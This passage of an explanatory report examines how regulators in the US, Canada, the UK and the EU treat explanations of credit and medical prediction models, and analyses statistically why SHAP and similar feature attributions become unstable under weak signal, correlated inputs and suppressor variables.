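The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may be relevant to smaller banks with significant model risk. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing, but it covers other AI models. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe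 practices.

These limits do not affect Regulation B. A small bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would fall outside the guidance because of both its size and its choice of model, but it would still have to give every refused applicant specific and accurate reasons. It might struggle to do so, which is a reason to think the exclusion won't save lenders much work.

Most banks buy at least some of their models, and suppliers may withhold the code and data. The guidance's principles still apply to these models. Sound practice includes understanding a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether it stays accurate. In the surveys of UK firms described earlier, many fell well short of that understanding.

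*Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the OCC, which supervises national banks, also rescinds several older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, so the gap may not be permanent.

Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial supervisor, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers and trust companies as well as banks, and it expressly covers AI and machine learning. Institutions must decide how much explainability each use requires, based on the risk involved. The guideline does not specify a method or a minimum standard.

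In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. In it, the regulator invites banks to consider how interpretable and explainable a model is when they rate its complexity. A model that nobody can explain therefore attracts more scrutiny, but the bank may still use it. The European Central Bank is somewhat stricter about capital models. In its 2025 guide, it expects machine-learning models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

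Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, in their paper for the Bank for International Settlements, observe that most guidance on model risk does not mention explainability by name. The need for it is implied by requirements to document, validate and oversee models. They also point out that explanation methods can be unstable and that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is adequate. A supervisor would therefore have little basis for setting a numerical standard.

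### Europe's right to an explanation

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives a person subject to an automated decision the right to request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this covered. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22.

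A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be sufficient.

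The Court suggested that one way to comply is to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. SHAP values don't provide this information, as the earlier lending example showed. A company can find it by changing an input and running the model again, but the answer is only certain to hold for the model that made the decision. An applicant who pays down their credit cards and reapplies after the lender has retrained the model may still be refused, and the judgment does not address that problem.

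Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, but the Court held that secrecy does not automatically excuse a company from giving an explanation. If a company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

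This right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. A 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA made the right harder to avoid. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The agency may then have to explain the score, even though the lender turned the customer down.

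Borrowers have a more specific right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness with automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a person to intervene. This right includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision.

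The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess an individual's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the lender, to interpret its output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, which includes interpreting its output correctly, recognising the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding it. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear explanation from the lender of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

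The high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect on lenders before December 2027.

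### Medical software and its users

Medical rules mostly govern what software makers tell clinicians, and they rarely give patients a right to an explanation. In the United States, whether software needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends partly on whether clinicians can review its recommendations.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must use medical information to support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical signals or images, such as X-rays, cannot qualify, even if its recommendations are well explained. A tool that uses ordinary hospital records to suggest follow-up care for patients at risk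 of readmission might qualify.

The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used to build it and how well it performed in clinical validation. The revision relaxed the agency's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Developers must meet the conditions in the law to qualify for the exemption, but they do not have to follow the guidance.

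Independent review is hard to define for a noisy prediction. A doctor can check whether a patient was admitted three times last year, but can't tell from the patient's notes whether three admissions should raise the risk of readmission by eight percentage points or by three. With an attribution chart, a clinician may therefore be able to check the inputs but still have to rely on the software for the weights. If a developer relied on such a chart to show that clinicians could review the basis of a recommendation, it would matter a great deal whether the chart was faithful.

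In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary transparency principles for software that does count as a medical device and uses machine learning. The principles recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that is available. This last condition allows for devices that have no understandable logic to report.

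Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers of federally certified electronic health record software to let users see 31 items about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its inputs, uses to avoid, how the developer tested it for validity and fairness, and how often it will be updated. The items describe the tool in general and do not explain any one patient's score. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider effort to simplify certification.

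The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not explicitly require software to explain its predictions. Makers must provide instructions that cover the device's performance and risks, and they must design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. Under the repeatability requirement, a regulator could reasonably object if a device's SHAP chart changed each time a nurse reopened the same record. But the requirement would not obviously prevent the chart from changing after the maker retrained the model.

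The rights described above do little for European patients. Article 86 covers AI that sorts emergency patients by urgency, but not most medical devices. The data protection right applies only to solely automated decisions, so it doesn't cover a doctor's decision that weighs a risk score alongside other information. A patient in Vienna may therefore have no right to an explanation of the readmission score that influenced their discharge, even though a customer there who is refused a €10 phone contract can demand an explanation.

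### The rules compared

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must contain | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors used | In force |
| CFPB Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Refused applicant | The same, as applied to complex algorithms | Withdrawn May 2025 |
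| Colorado AI law | Bank customer | Use of AI, data behind a refusal, a way to correct it | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US SR 26-2 | Bank's validators and supervisors | Evidence of conceptual soundness, possibly including interpretability measures | In effect, not binding |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Institution and its supervisor | Explainability suited to the model's risk | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
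| UK SS1/23 | Bank and its supervisor | Explainability as a factor in rating complexity | In effect as a supervisory expectation |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | Person subject to an automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Borrower who asks | Clear explanation of the credit assessment | Due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
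| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organisation and staff using the system | Enough information to interpret and oversee its output | Postponed to December 2027 for credit, August 2028 for devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | Role of the AI and main elements of the decision | Little practical effect expected before December 2027 |
| US Cures Act exemption | Clinician | Basis of the recommendation, open to independent review | In force; FDA guidance revised January 2026 |
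| US health record certification | Clinician and hospital | 31 items about each predictive tool | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | User of the device | Performance and risks, no explicit duty to explain predictions | In force |

### How faithful and how stable?

Regulation B and the Court of Justice come closest to requiring faithful explanations. Regulation B refers to factors "actually considered or scored" and the Court to principles "actually applied", so an invented but plausible reason would fail under both. However, neither provides a test for faithfulness. A lender can compute attributions by several methods, each faithful in its own sense, and neither specifies which one identifies the principal reasons. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but it sets no comparable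 requirement for their explanations.

The texts contain even less about stability. Suppose a lender lists four reasons in each notice, and an applicant's fourth- and fifth-largest attributions are really 2.0 and 1.9 percentage points. If sampling adds an independent, normally distributed error to each, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the two will swap places in about 41% of runs. The lender may have complied with Regulation B whichever reason it prints, because both factors counted against the applicant by almost the same amount. A method that changes the first reason between runs is harder to defend, but the regulation has no rule against that either.

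Record-keeping affects whether anyone could discover such a problem. Earnest's settlement requires it to keep an inventory of its models, including their parameters and training data, and to store the inputs and prediction for each application. An investigator with those records could rerun a model and confirm that it produced the score. To reproduce a SHAP-based reason, the investigator would also need the reference cases and the random seed, but the settlement's list of account records does not mention either.

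## Why does weak signal make attributions unstable?

Even if a lender can exactly reproduce a SHAP-based reason for refusing a loan, that reason might have been different if the lender had trained its model on another sample of borrowers. A linear model is simple enough to show how this risk depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

### From noisy outcomes to noisy attributions

Suppose that y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε. Both inputs are standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ, and the noise ε has variance σ². An analyst fits this model to n cases by least squares and obtains the estimates b₁ and b₂. The SHAP value of input i in a linear model is

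φᵢ = bᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ in the reference data)

so any error in the coefficient passes straight into the attribution. For an applicant one standard deviation above the reference average on both inputs, the attributions are simply b₁ and b₂.

The errors in the coefficients come from the noise. Under the usual least-squares assumptions,

Var(b₁) = Var(b₂) = σ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

Cov(b₁, b₂) = −ρσ² / (n(1 − ρ²))

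The covariance is negative for positively correlated inputs, because a sample that overstates the effect of one tends to understate the effect of the other. The variance of the difference is therefore

Var(b₁ − b₂) = 2σ²(1 + ρ) / (n(1 − ρ²)) = 2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

and its square root is the standard error. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the same expression as the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can achieve. If the errors are normally distributed, the estimates put the two inputs in the wrong order with probability Φ(−|β₁ − β₂| / standard error), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

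With 5,000 cases, a correlation of 0.8 between the two inputs and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of the difference between the estimated coefficients is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045. If the true coefficients are 0.06 and 0.04, the inputs explain about 0.9% of the variance, and the estimates rank the inputs wrongly about 33% of the time. Two analysts with separate samples of 5,000 would disagree about the order 44% of the time. If the coefficients are instead 0.6 and 0.4, with everything else unchanged, the inputs explain about 47% of the variance, and the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 4 in a million.

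| Correlation between inputs | Standard error of the difference | Wrong order, coefficients 0.06 and 0.04 | Wrong order, coefficients 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 16% | Practically never |
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 33% | 4 in a million |
| 0.95 | 0.089 | 41% | 1.3% |

Weak signal can cause the problem on its own, though correlation makes it worse. To cut the error rate from 33% to 5%, the analyst would need about 68,000 cases, compared with about 680 for the stronger coefficients. For a given correlation and ratio of coefficients, the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio.

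The combined effect of the two inputs is much easier to estimate than their separate effects. The standard error of b₁ + b₂ is √(2σ²/(n(1 + ρ))), or 0.015, so the true total of 0.10 is nearly seven standard errors from zero. The analyst can be confident that the pair matters without knowing how much each input contributes.

Noise makes attributions unstable only when data is limited, since the resulting errors all vanish as n grows. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to pin down the model. It reports that, across four tabular datasets, explanations changed more under small alterations to the inputs when epistemic uncertainty was high. Noise increases the amount of data needed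 to reduce that uncertainty. Even a precisely estimated coefficient can mislead, for instance when an input improves the prediction only by cancelling an error in another input.

### Models that fit almost equally well

In the linear example, the wrong order reduces accuracy very little. Moving an amount δ from the first coefficient to the second raises the expected squared error by 2δ²(1 − ρ), or 0.4δ² at a correlation of 0.8. Swapping coefficients of 0.06 and 0.04 adds only 0.00016 to an error of 1. An analyst would need about 100,000 fresh test cases to tell the swapped model from the true one by accuracy with an expected t-statistic of 2. For coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, about 1,000 would be enough.

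*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) defines the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class whose loss, or measured error, is within a fixed tolerance of the lowest loss in that class. Suppose the best model has coefficients of 0.06 and 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.001. The set then includes models with coefficients ranging from 0.11 and −0.01 to 0.01 and 0.09. Some of these models rank the inputs in the opposite order, and some reverse the sign of the second coefficient. If the best coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4, the same tolerance allows a range only from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.55 and 0.45, so every model in the set ranks the first input higher.

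*VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising Rashomon sets, cites theoretical work showing that noise in a dataset makes these sets large. A large set may have the advantage of containing a simple model, but a SHAP value may then reflect an arbitrary choice among models that perform about equally well.

Models with similar accuracy can rank the same inputs very differently. For each of 81 simulated datasets, Wang and colleagues took ten models with accuracies within three percentage points of one another and ranked the inputs by SHAP. In one dataset, the same input ranked first under one model and 11th out of 20 under another. That case was unusually bad; an input's rank typically varied by about 10% of the number of inputs. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from a set of at least 10,000 near-optimal trees.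 On a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), the agreement was 0.71 for a diabetes dataset but −0.22 for a bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees raised the bank figure to 0.64.

The Rashomon set also depends on the sample, so examining the whole set does not solve the problem. Donnelly and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples, with replacement, from an artificial dataset of 124 cases. Depending on the sample, the set contained from ten to more than 10,000 models. In one sample, the importance of an input ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the set, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, the same input's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

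### How flexible models overfit

Suppose the analyst adds 100 irrelevant inputs to the linear model, uncorrelated with one another and with the original two. Their true coefficients are zero, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.014. The largest of the 100 estimates will typically have an absolute value of about 0.038, almost the same as the real coefficient of 0.04. A flexible model can also use combinations of inputs. The 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, and if the analyst tests the product of each pair separately, the largest chance effect will typically be about 0.054. Chance effects of this size would hardly matter if the real coefficients were 0.6 and 0.4.

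Neural networks seem to behave similarly. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), a study of networks trained on molecular data, found that adding many noise inputs could distort the SHAP rankings of inputs that were strongly predictive without the noise. The paper speculates that the network uses any combination of inputs that reduces its training error.

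Flexible models also divide credit unevenly among correlated inputs. The lasso tends to keep one of them and set the rest to zero, so a slight change in the data can move all the credit from one input to another. Boosted trees, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones, also favour one input, but less strongly. Caraker and colleagues simulated boosting with one-split trees and a correlation of 0.9, and the trees split on the favoured input in a group about twice as often as on the others.

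*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 600 cases with 1,000 inputs each, only ten of which carried any signal. After a single training run, SHAP gave the strongest of the ten an attribution of zero and ranked it 669th. A score that combined the results of 1,000 retrainings on bootstrapped data ranked the same input first.

Their work also shows that instability has causes besides noisy outcomes. They trained models to classify cancers from gene activity, using three different training and test splits of the same data. All three models classified the test cases perfectly, but SHAP ranked different genes highest each time. When there are far more genes than patients, several genes may each be enough for a perfect classification, and the data do not determine which one a model will use.

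### Few defaults, little information

When an outcome is rare, most of the information comes from the few cases in which it happens. Logistic regression models the log-odds of default as a weighted sum of the inputs. If defaults are rare and the inputs are roughly normal, the standard error of the difference between two of its coefficients is approximately

√(2 / (D(1 − ρ)))

where D is the number of defaults. The number of repaid loans drops out of the formula.

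If a lender has 5,000 loans, of which 50 defaulted, and its model uses two inputs with a correlation of 0.8 and log-odds coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, the model's AUC would be about 0.75, which is typical for credit. The standard error of the difference between the estimated coefficients would be 0.45, so the chance of ranking the inputs wrongly is again about 33%. Adding another 50,000 borrowers who repaid would hardly change that chance, but with 5,000 defaults it would fall to about 4 in a million.

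A large credit card lender can collect that many defaults. A bank that lends to big companies may never see that many, and a hospital that wants to predict deaths after an uncommon operation may never have enough cases either.

### Three sources of variation

An attribution can change because of the training sample, the training seed or sampling inside the explainer. Studies of instability often vary more than one of these at a time, but each has a different remedy.

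| Source | What changes | Effect of more training data | Effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | The borrowers or patients in the data | Shrinks roughly as 1/√n | Can measure the variation but not remove it |
| Training seed | Random starting weights, random subsets of the data | Usually shrinks, but not if inputs are interchangeable | Averaging over many models removes it |
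| Explainer sampling | Reference cases and subsets of inputs | No direct effect | Shrinks with more reference cases and subsets |

The misranking in the linear example comes entirely from the training sample. An analyst can estimate how much the coefficients vary between samples by bootstrapping, as Xiang and colleagues did. But the average coefficients from 1,000 bootstrap samples will be very close to the original estimates, so if the original ranking was wrong, the ranking of the averages will probably be wrong too.

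The training seed affects neural networks and many tree methods, but not ordinary least squares, which has a single best solution unless some inputs duplicate others exactly. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023) found that neural networks retrained on the same credit data gave different SHAP values, although their accuracy stayed at about 78–80%. Logistic regression gave consistent explanations under different fitting settings, but a new sample of borrowers could still change its coefficients.

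Caraker and colleagues partly separated the first two sources on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. They trained 50 models on the same cases with different seeds, and the ranking was unstable for 23% of the 435 pairs of inputs. When each run also used a different split into training and test cases, the figure rose to 37%. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) varied the model's seed and the explainer's seed separately for models of students on online courses. It found that the importance of inputs varied widely when the model's seed changed.

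To reduce variation between seeds, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models. The average is more stable, but it describes what the training procedure tends to produce. A refused applicant in the United States is entitled to reasons based on the one model used for the decision, and those may differ from the reasons the average suggests.

The third source, the explainer's sampling of reference cases, remains even if nobody retrains the model. If the explainer draws 100 reference cases at random, the average of a standardised input among them has a standard error of 0.1. For the applicant one standard deviation above average, each attribution therefore has a standard error of 10% of its size. This percentage is the same for a coefficient of 0.06 as for one of 0.6, so weak signal does not increase the relative error from explainer sampling in a linear model.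 By comparison, sampling error in the training data gives the coefficient of 0.06 a standard error of 39% of its size with 5,000 training cases, and 9% with 100,000.

When Hwang and colleagues varied the two kinds of seed separately, the model's seed generally caused more disagreement on their smaller datasets, of 392 and 988 cases, while the explainer's sampling caused more on the two with about 45,000 cases each. This may partly be because more data narrows the choice of models, whereas 100 reference cases give about the same sampling error however large the dataset is. Using 10,000 reference cases would cut that error to a tenth but take roughly 100 times as much computation. That could take a long time, since one of their runs, which explained 9,000 cases with 100 reference cases each, took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

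### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers have proved theorems showing that feature attribution has limits in principle. The best-known of these theorems is not about noise, so it does not explain why attributions fail on noisy data.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

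The theorem concerns using an attribution to infer how the model responds to small changes in an input, for example whether a slightly smaller loan would lower the predicted risk. If the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are, and some reference cases lie outside the range of those changes, no rule based only on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

To see why, suppose that two models use only the loan amount, and both predict a risk of 25% for the applicant and 10% on average for the reference data. Completeness requires the attribution to be 15 percentage points in both cases. Yet near the applicant's loan amount, the risk may rise with the amount in one model and fall in the other. The proof constructs such a pair for any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart.

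This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted whether raising an input would raise the output about as well as guessing. On simple tabular data, gradients and LIME could do better. The paper recommends changing the input and running the model again to see the effect directly.

The theorem is about one fixed, trained model. It does not depend on sample size, noise or retraining, so it would hold even for a model trained on unlimited, noise-free data. It does not apply to linear models, whose attributions can reveal their slopes, although the linear model in this section gave unstable rankings. It also does not show that SHAP computes Shapley values incorrectly. Caraker and colleagues wrongly summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

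Their own theorem is closer to the problem of instability. It concerns three properties of a ranking of inputs: it matches the attributions of whichever model it describes, it is the same for every model, and it has no ties. If two models give a pair of inputs opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties, because either order would be wrong for one of the models.

The proof takes only a few lines and has been checked by computer. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether acceptable models rank the inputs differently. With coefficients of 0.06 and 0.04, some models within a tolerance of 0.001 rank one input first and others rank the other first, so the theorem applies. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, every model within that tolerance ranks the same input first, so a single ranking can be right for all of them.

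## Do attribution methods find the inputs that matter when the truth is known?

Nobody knows exactly which inputs drive loan defaults or share returns, so real data can't show whether an attribution is right. Researchers instead generate data from a formula they choose, train a model on that data, and check whether the attributions pick out the inputs in the formula. Most of these tests measure data alignment, because they compare the attributions with the formula and not with the trained model, so an explanation can fail them even if it describes the model perfectly.

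### Irrelevant inputs

Shi and colleagues built the ChaosMining benchmark to test whether attribution methods can separate predictive inputs from irrelevant ones. In the numerical tests, the outcome depends on only the first few inputs. By default, the researchers generate 10,000 cases, each with 100 irrelevant inputs, train a small neural network on four-fifths of the cases, and apply saliency, DeepLift, integrated gradients and feature ablation. If k inputs matter, a method's score is the share of those inputs that have one of its k largest attributions.

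Saliency, the simplest of the four methods, consistently scored best. All the methods scored higher when the network predicted more accurately, for instance because it had more training data. The pattern was similar for sound recordings with irrelevant noise in most channels. Saliency scored 0.81 on a recurrent network that recognised 76% of the spoken words, but only 0.51 on a transformer that recognised 26%.

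Saliency may lead partly because of how the methods are scored. Suppose a network has correctly learned that y = x₀² but also gives an irrelevant input a slope of 0.02. When x₀ is 0.1 and the irrelevant input is 1, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.02, so saliency ranks the two inputs correctly. Integrated gradients, with zeros as the reference case, gives them 0.01 and 0.02, so it ranks the irrelevant input first and is marked wrong, even though that input did contribute more to this prediction.

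The benchmark's outcomes contain almost no noise. Finding the inputs that matter is much harder when the signal is weak, as a linear example shows. Suppose ten of 100 uncorrelated inputs matter equally and together explain 0.4% of the variance, about as much as the best model of monthly share returns. An analyst fits a linear regression to 8,000 independent cases and ranks the inputs by their average absolute SHAP values. On average, only four or five of the ten relevant inputs will rank in the top ten. Getting nine of them there takes about 36,000 cases. If the outcome were almost free of noise, a few hundred cases would be enough to get all ten.

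### Noisy outcomes and badly measured inputs

In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods under conditions closer to those in finance and medicine. They took inputs from real datasets, generated outcomes from known formulas, and added enough noise that the inputs could explain 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the variance in outcomes. They then trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 300 to 1,000 cases. Their own method, LMDI+, separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better than LIME or TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models.

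Their hardest test had 250 cases and 100 inputs, which could explain at most 10% of the variance in the outcome. Only six inputs affected the outcome. These six and 44 irrelevant inputs were all correlated with one another, and the other 50 were unrelated to anything. When the correlation was strong, LIME and TreeSHAP ranked the 50 unrelated inputs above the six that mattered. This is probably because the forest could use any of the 44 correlated inputs in place of the six, which split the credit among them, while each unrelated input had no substitutes and so got all the credit for its chance fit to the data.

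LMDI+ ranked the six first at every level of correlation, but it does so partly by fitting a new model to the actual outcomes, with the trees' splits as inputs. It may therefore rank the inputs well because the new model is better than the forest, not because it describes the forest more accurately. The 10% ceiling is also high, at about twice the 4.9% in the earlier lending example and 25 times the figure for monthly share returns.

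Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, simulated a steelmaking furnace and added random errors to the inputs in the training data to mimic poor measurement. They then compared the explanations with the true slopes of the simulated process. Explanations based on slopes generally got worse as the models' predictions got worse.

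SHAP and LIME scored poorly even without added errors, but this is weak evidence against them because the scoring multiplies every attribution by the input's value. That turns a slope into a contribution, but a SHAP value is already one. The paper acknowledges that its metric favours slope-based methods.

### Correlated inputs in a Bank of England simulation

Cickovic and Serafino tested the effect of correlation with far more data in their Bank of England blog post. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 inputs and an outcome set by a linear formula plus noise. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, but a few were stronger.

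They fitted four models to each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. They then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input varies, and compared these rankings with the order of the coefficients in the formula. They repeated the procedure 500 times and reported the rank agreement for the top ten inputs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

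Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the inputs were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no real importance moved up.

The simulation compares the explanations with the formula that generated the data, so it measures data alignment. The post describes the errors as obscuring what drives a model's behaviour, which would make them failures of faithfulness. The results do not establish this, because a bad ranking could come from the explanation method or from a model that had learned the wrong weights.

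For the linear regression, comparing each explanation with the fitted coefficients would easily separate them. Estimation error should be small with this much data. By the formula in the previous section, two coefficients that differ by 0.02 would swap order in only about 0.2% of samples if their inputs had a correlation of 0.2 and the noise had a variance of 1. The post does not report the noise level. For the tree models, uneven division of credit among correlated inputs may also contribute.

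### Inputs that only cancel noise

Correlation can also make an input useful to a model when it has no relationship with the outcome. Suppose that

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

y = s

where the signal s and the disturbance d are independent and each has a variance of 1. On its own, x₁ explains half the variance of y, and x₂ explains none. But x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best model gives x₂ a weight of −1. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another input.

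*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

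SHAP assigns such an input a large attribution. For a case with s = 0.5 and d = 2, x₁ is 2.5 and x₂ is 2. With the average case as the reference, their SHAP values are 2.5 and −2. If s and d are normally distributed, x₂ receives 41% of the total absolute attribution across all cases. Adding noise to the outcome does not change this share, since the best model is still x₁ − x₂. More training data would not change it either, though it would reduce the instability described in the previous section.

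Another version of SHAP accounts for correlation by filling in missing inputs with values typical of similar cases. For the same case, it gives attributions of 0.875 and −0.375, and the suppressor's overall share falls to 31%. Cickovic and Serafino consider this version hard to use on large problems because it requires estimating how all the inputs vary together.

Another approach scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, which matches their relationship with the outcome. However, it would also give a high score to a second measurement of the marker, even if the model ignored that measurement completely. The method avoids crediting suppressors, but it is somewhat less faithful to the model.

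### Tests with suppressor variables

Wilming and colleagues tested these methods on small artificial images. The signal that identified an image's class appeared only in the left half, and a disturbance covered the upper left and upper right corners. Pixels in the upper right could therefore help a model only by cancelling the disturbance. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on them. Accuracy rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to nearly 100% at the strongest signal.

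The AUC measured how well each explanation separated pixels related to the class from the others. With no signal, every method scored at chance. As the signal grew, the covariance method became almost perfect and SHAP did moderately well, but LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, too low to be reliable. Permutation importance gave less weight to the corner that contained only signal than to the corner that contained only disturbance.

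*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms the problem mathematically for two inputs by deriving formulas for the importance that different methods assign. When the inputs are correlated, several methods cannot assign zero importance to the suppressor.

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the tests to non-linear problems. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in 64-by-64-pixel images, with 40,000 images per dataset, and tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model. Some images had a background of independent random pixels. In others, neighbouring background pixels were correlated, so pixels outside the figure could act as suppressors.

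They measured the models' accuracy at a range of signal strengths, but scored the explanations at only one for each problem and background, chosen so that accuracy was at least 80%. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how explanations change as the signal weakens. Better predictions can come with worse explanations. On the linear problem, accuracy was about 90% with independent backgrounds and almost 100% with correlated ones, yet across the benchmark correlated backgrounds usually made explanations worse. This qualifies Shi and colleagues' finding that explanations improve with prediction, since their numerical data had no suppressors.

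On two of the four problems with correlated backgrounds, an edge-detection filter with no access to the model beat nearly all the explanation methods. The comparison favors the filter because the figures have sharp edges and the backgrounds are smooth, whereas a table of loan applications has no edges to detect. Still, a heat map that outlines the right object is poor evidence that the method reveals anything about the model.

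Later work has tried to remove suppressors from explanations. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) start with a local linear explanation such as LIME, then convert its weights much as the covariance method does. After extensive tuning, their method consistently beat the others on the XAI-TRIS data. It probably has the same drawback as the covariance method, since an input can vary with the model's output without affecting it.

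*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines another option, replacing the inputs with uncorrelated versions before training. In the two-input example, the result depends on how the analyst does this. Removing from x₁ the part that x₂ predicts leaves x₂, the suppressor, with no weight. Removing from x₂ the part that x₁ predicts gives the new inputs equal weight. A symmetric method that changes both inputs as little as possible gives the new x₂ a third of the total weight. The first method works best, but to choose it the analyst would have to know which input was the suppressor.

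### Simulations built for finance

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) simulates share returns, loan defaults and fraud. In each simulation, about two inputs cause the outcome and two or three others are only correlated with it. For boosted-tree models, SHAP ranked the true causes highest 98% of the time, and the models' built-in importance scores did so every time.

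These results do not carry over to real markets. The share-return model explained 95% of the variance, far more than any model of real monthly returns does, and the paper used a single random seed. Gradient methods also did poorly on the tree models, but this was inevitable because trees have no useful gradients.

The fraud simulation is more useful. Some of its inputs are consequences of fraud, such as a later lock on the account, and these often received substantial attributions. Knowing that locked accounts predict fraud would do little to help a bank prevent it.

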